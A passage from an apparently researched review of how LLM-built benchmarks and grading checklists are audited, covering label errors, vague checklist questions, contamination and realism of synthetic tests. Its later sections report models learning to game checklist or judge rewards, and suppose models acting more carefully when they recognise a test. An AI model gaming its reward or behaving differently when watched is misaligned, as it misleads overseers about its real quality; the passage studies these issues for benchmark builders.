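GPT-5 moved from last place to first. With only 50 tasks, the original gaps of up to 6 points were too small to rank the models, so the faults mainly hid large differences between them. The clearer instructions may also have made the tasks easier. Cao found a similar effect by dropping the seven ambiguous tasks instead of rewriting them. This raised GPT-5's score by 4.5 points and two other models' scores by less than one point each, so the faulty tasks had biased the comparison against GPT-5.

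*𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's third version of tau-bench, includes many fixes from outside audits. Cao counted changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven ambiguous ones. But Sierra changed only the tasks, not the policy. Two tasks that rely on the same unclear policy clause now have opposite answers, depending on what the simulated user asks for. Cao recommends clarifying the policy instead, because one added sentence would also cover future tasks. Similarly, in a feedback benchmark, it is better to put a word limit in the request than to define "short" separately in each checklist.

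### Fault rates in model-written material

MedCalc-Bench tests whether LLMs can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. Its pipeline used GPT-3.5 to match notes to calculators, GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts, and scripts to compute the answers. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute each answer five times without seeing the original label. They accepted a new label only if at least four runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the test labels are wrong or belong to questions that the notes can't answer.

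Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers themselves. They agreed with the new labels in 74% of cases and with the original ones in 20%. The 20% doesn't represent the accuracy of the whole benchmark because these were the worst cases, but the new labels were evidently far from perfect too. Leading models scored 16 to 23 points lower with the original labels than with the new ones. Part of that difference may come from mistakes that these models share with Gemini.

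Audits that separate the parts of an item are more useful to builders, because the parts can have very different fault rates:

| Source | Material | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| *RealCompanion* | Reference replies | 0.5% |
| *RealCompanion* | Written reasons for those replies | Nearly 20% |
| *τ-Emotion-Bench* | Whole tasks, before correction | 17% |
| *X-Coder* | Task descriptions | 10.0% |
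| *X-Coder* | Reference solutions | 12.7% |
| *X-Coder* | Expected test results | 12.7% |

*RealCompanion* (2026) tests how well models understand people from long real conversations. A model that had no part in building the benchmark audited all 1,533 items. People then checked a sample of its findings, confirming faults in 34 of 40 flagged items and finding none in 50 unflagged ones. A good reference response doesn't guarantee a good explanation, which is a risk for pipelines like FB-Bench's, where a model first explains why the user is dissatisfied and then builds on that explanation.

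*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) tests agents with emotional customers, and people corrected 101 of its 580 generated tasks before release. *X-Coder* (2026) produces coding tasks for training, not testing, but its audit of 150 tasks shows the benefit of sorting faults by cause. Tasks that don't specify their input and output accounted for 94% of the wrong test results, and a simple program can filter them out.

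Audits by models need human checks. In *MeditronFO* (2026), which also concerns training data, a clinician found factual errors in 6 of 60 synthetic medical items. Two model judges each flagged only three of the six. On a larger set of synthetic patient cases, one judge flagged 24% and the other 9%, so the choice of auditor could more than double the apparent fault rate. *RealCompanion*'s auditor raised hundreds of false alarms on its first pass because its instructions were faulty.

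### Kinds of checklist fault

Checklists have faults of their own. For *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), three experts wrote free-form criticisms of real checklists, and GPT-5.2 proposed categories. The experts revised these until further checklists revealed no new kinds of fault. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the resulting scheme, called RIFT, to medical benchmarks. The examples below are invented and refer to the notice about the water supply:

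| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | "Is the notice friendly?", with no standard for friendliness |
| Several requirements in one question | "Does it give the day and both times?" |
| No basis for checking | "Is the stated cause of the outage correct?", without the cause |
| Missing question | Nothing about the address |
| Redundant | Two questions about the end time |
| Does not separate answers | "Does it mention water?" |
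| Easy to game | A point for every practical tip, however trivial |

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes "phantom criteria", which are requirements that the task never stated. These can also arise when a model rewrites a task without updating its scoring. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit that found 22 bugs in seven robot benchmarks, describes a task in which the robot must put down a shoe. The scoring program also checks which way the toe points, but the instruction doesn't mention the shoe's direction.

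### Using disagreement to find unclear questions

Reading every question for such faults takes time, but comparing human and model verdicts can identify the questions to read first. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*. They used a 21-question checklist on how well research papers report certain statistical models. Experts had already applied it to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder, and five LLMs answered the same questions.

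The LLMs' average agreement rate with the experts ranged from about 10% to nearly 100%, depending on the question. The 10% rate was on a yes/no question about whether a paper included plots for every model tested. The LLMs often answered yes if they found one plot, while the experts required all of them. Because 10% is far below chance, the LLMs must have interpreted the question differently from the experts, which points to the question's wording rather than a weak judge as the cause.

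The researchers split questions that mixed partial and complete reporting, made vague ones more specific and dropped four. The results for the same 38 papers were:

| Judge | Kappa, original | Kappa, revised | Rank correlation, original | Rank correlation, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Magistral Small | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
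| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Kappa rose for every judge. The rank correlation, which compares the order of the papers by total score, rose for four judges but fell for GPT-5 mini, which had the highest kappa. With only 38 papers, the fall could be due to chance, but higher agreement on individual questions evidently doesn't guarantee a better ranking.

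Dropping difficult questions raises agreement even if the new wording of the others doesn't help, and van der Kuil and colleagues did not separate the two effects. They also converted the experts' old answers to fit the new questions instead of collecting new answers. Still, their method has an advantage over the one Han and Kim tested, which relied on disagreement between model judges. Van der Kuil and colleagues used human verdicts both to find the unclear questions and to see how the experts had read them.

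A benchmark builder could have people and a judge model grade the same 100 answers, then sort the checklist questions by how often the two agree. Questions on which the judge is consistently more lenient or stricter than people are the best candidates for rewriting. The builder should then test the new wording on different answers that people have also graded.

### When benchmarks enter training

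Training data includes much of the public web, so it may include published benchmarks. Bean and colleagues consider such contamination likely even when developers act in good faith. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which models did much better than on new questions of the same kind.

A leaked checklist can reveal requirements missing from the request. In the 2025 RefineBench experiment, showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the complete checklist raised its final score by 44.5 points. A model that had only been trained on the checklist would recall it less well, so this gain is best treated as an upper limit on the effect of a leak.

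Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and adding a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Builders can also search the web for their items. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that does this for multiple-choice tests, found that GPT-5 with Google search was the most reliable combination. Finding an item online doesn't show that a particular model learned from it.

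Some developers deliberately train models on benchmark labels. Ye and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of a model, rewarding one for matching MedCalc-Bench's original labels and the other for matching the recomputed ones. The second copy scored 13.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 10.6 to 16.6) on cases that physicians had labelled. These were disputed cases, so the difference is probably smaller on ordinary ones. Still, the benchmark's mistakes affected what the model learned as well as how it scored.

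A model trained with a checklist as the reward can also learn to satisfy the questions without improving its answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two kinds of gaps in a checklist that allow this, missing questions that leave errors unchecked and vague questions that let wrong answers pass. The overviews that models learned to write in early RLCF training exploited such a gap.

Suh and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. They trained a writing assistant using a role-playing simulator and model judges that gave overall scores, not checklist verdicts. The assistant gained 20 points in the judges' scores, but people noticed no improvement. A checklist might have limited this effect or only changed which flaws in the judging the assistant exploited.

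Training methods can adapt when a model starts to game its reward. For example, DR Tulu, a system described in the survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, keeps adding negative criteria for the tricks it detects during training. A published benchmark can't add criteria without making old and new scores incomparable. It is safer to have people compare answers from before and after training without using the checklist.

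### Whether synthetic scenarios look real

A benchmark predicts how a model responds to real users only if the model behaves the same way in the test. If the model recognises a scenario as artificial, it may respond more carefully. Audits should therefore first establish how realistic the test material is.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested automatic reviewers on research papers with contradictions inserted by a model. Human raters checked 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. The reviewing systems did worse on real mistakes than on the inserted ones, so the benchmark probably overstates their ability.

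In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 164 of 196 model-written programs (83.7%) for students' work and rated the synthetic errors as more plausible than real ones. But as a set, the synthetic errors were less varied than real ones. Faulty conditions and boundary errors made up 68% of them, while real students often made several mistakes at once or chose the wrong approach.

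Both studies used human raters, so they don't measure whether a model would recognise the material as a test. Text can contain clues that human readers miss, like those the classifier picked up in the preference leakage experiments. Builders of feedback benchmarks could train a similar classifier to tell real complaints from simulated ones and publish its accuracy. Accuracy well above chance would mean that the simulated complaints differ systematically from real ones, even if annotators find them convincing.

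### What builders should disclose

Bean and colleagues provide a checklist for benchmark authors and suggest publishing it as an appendix, with a reason for every item skipped. Zhu and colleagues ask authors to release their data and code, report statistical significance and simple baselines, and estimate how much known flaws affect the scores. Both sets of advice cover benchmarks in general. Bean and colleagues' checklist includes verifying automatically generated items, but not reporting which model wrote them or how.

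For a model-written feedback or judging benchmark, authors should also publish the following:

| Information | What it lets readers check |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the generator, judge and user simulator | Whether any of them is related to a candidate |
| All prompts and settings | Whether the instructions introduced a bias, and whether another generator gives the same ranking |
| Share of items that people edited, with the drafts | How much human review changed |
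| Rejected items and the reasons | Whether the filter favoured some candidates |
| Human agreement for each item type, before discussion | Which parts of the score are reliable |
| Version number and list of corrections | Whether two published scores are comparable |

Outsiders could measure the effects of FB-Bench's difficulty filter and human revision if they had the rejected items and the number of edited drafts.

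*MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how models handle misleading context, documents its audit well. Its builders fixed a sample of 150 items before annotation began, with set numbers from each source. Two people judged each item independently, and the paper reports the results from before disagreements were resolved, broken down by source and question. Both annotators approved 149 of the 150 items. If the items were a simple random sample, the true fault rate could be as high as 3.7%. The annotators belonged to the builders' research group and could not consult outside sources, so an independent audit might find more faults.

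Publishing the complete record for every item makes contamination more likely, because the drafts and checklists can end up in training data. Builders can publish it for some items and keep the rest private, if both sets come from the same pipeline and outside auditors can inspect the private set. If a new model does much better on the public items than on the private ones, and older models do not, contamination is a likely cause.
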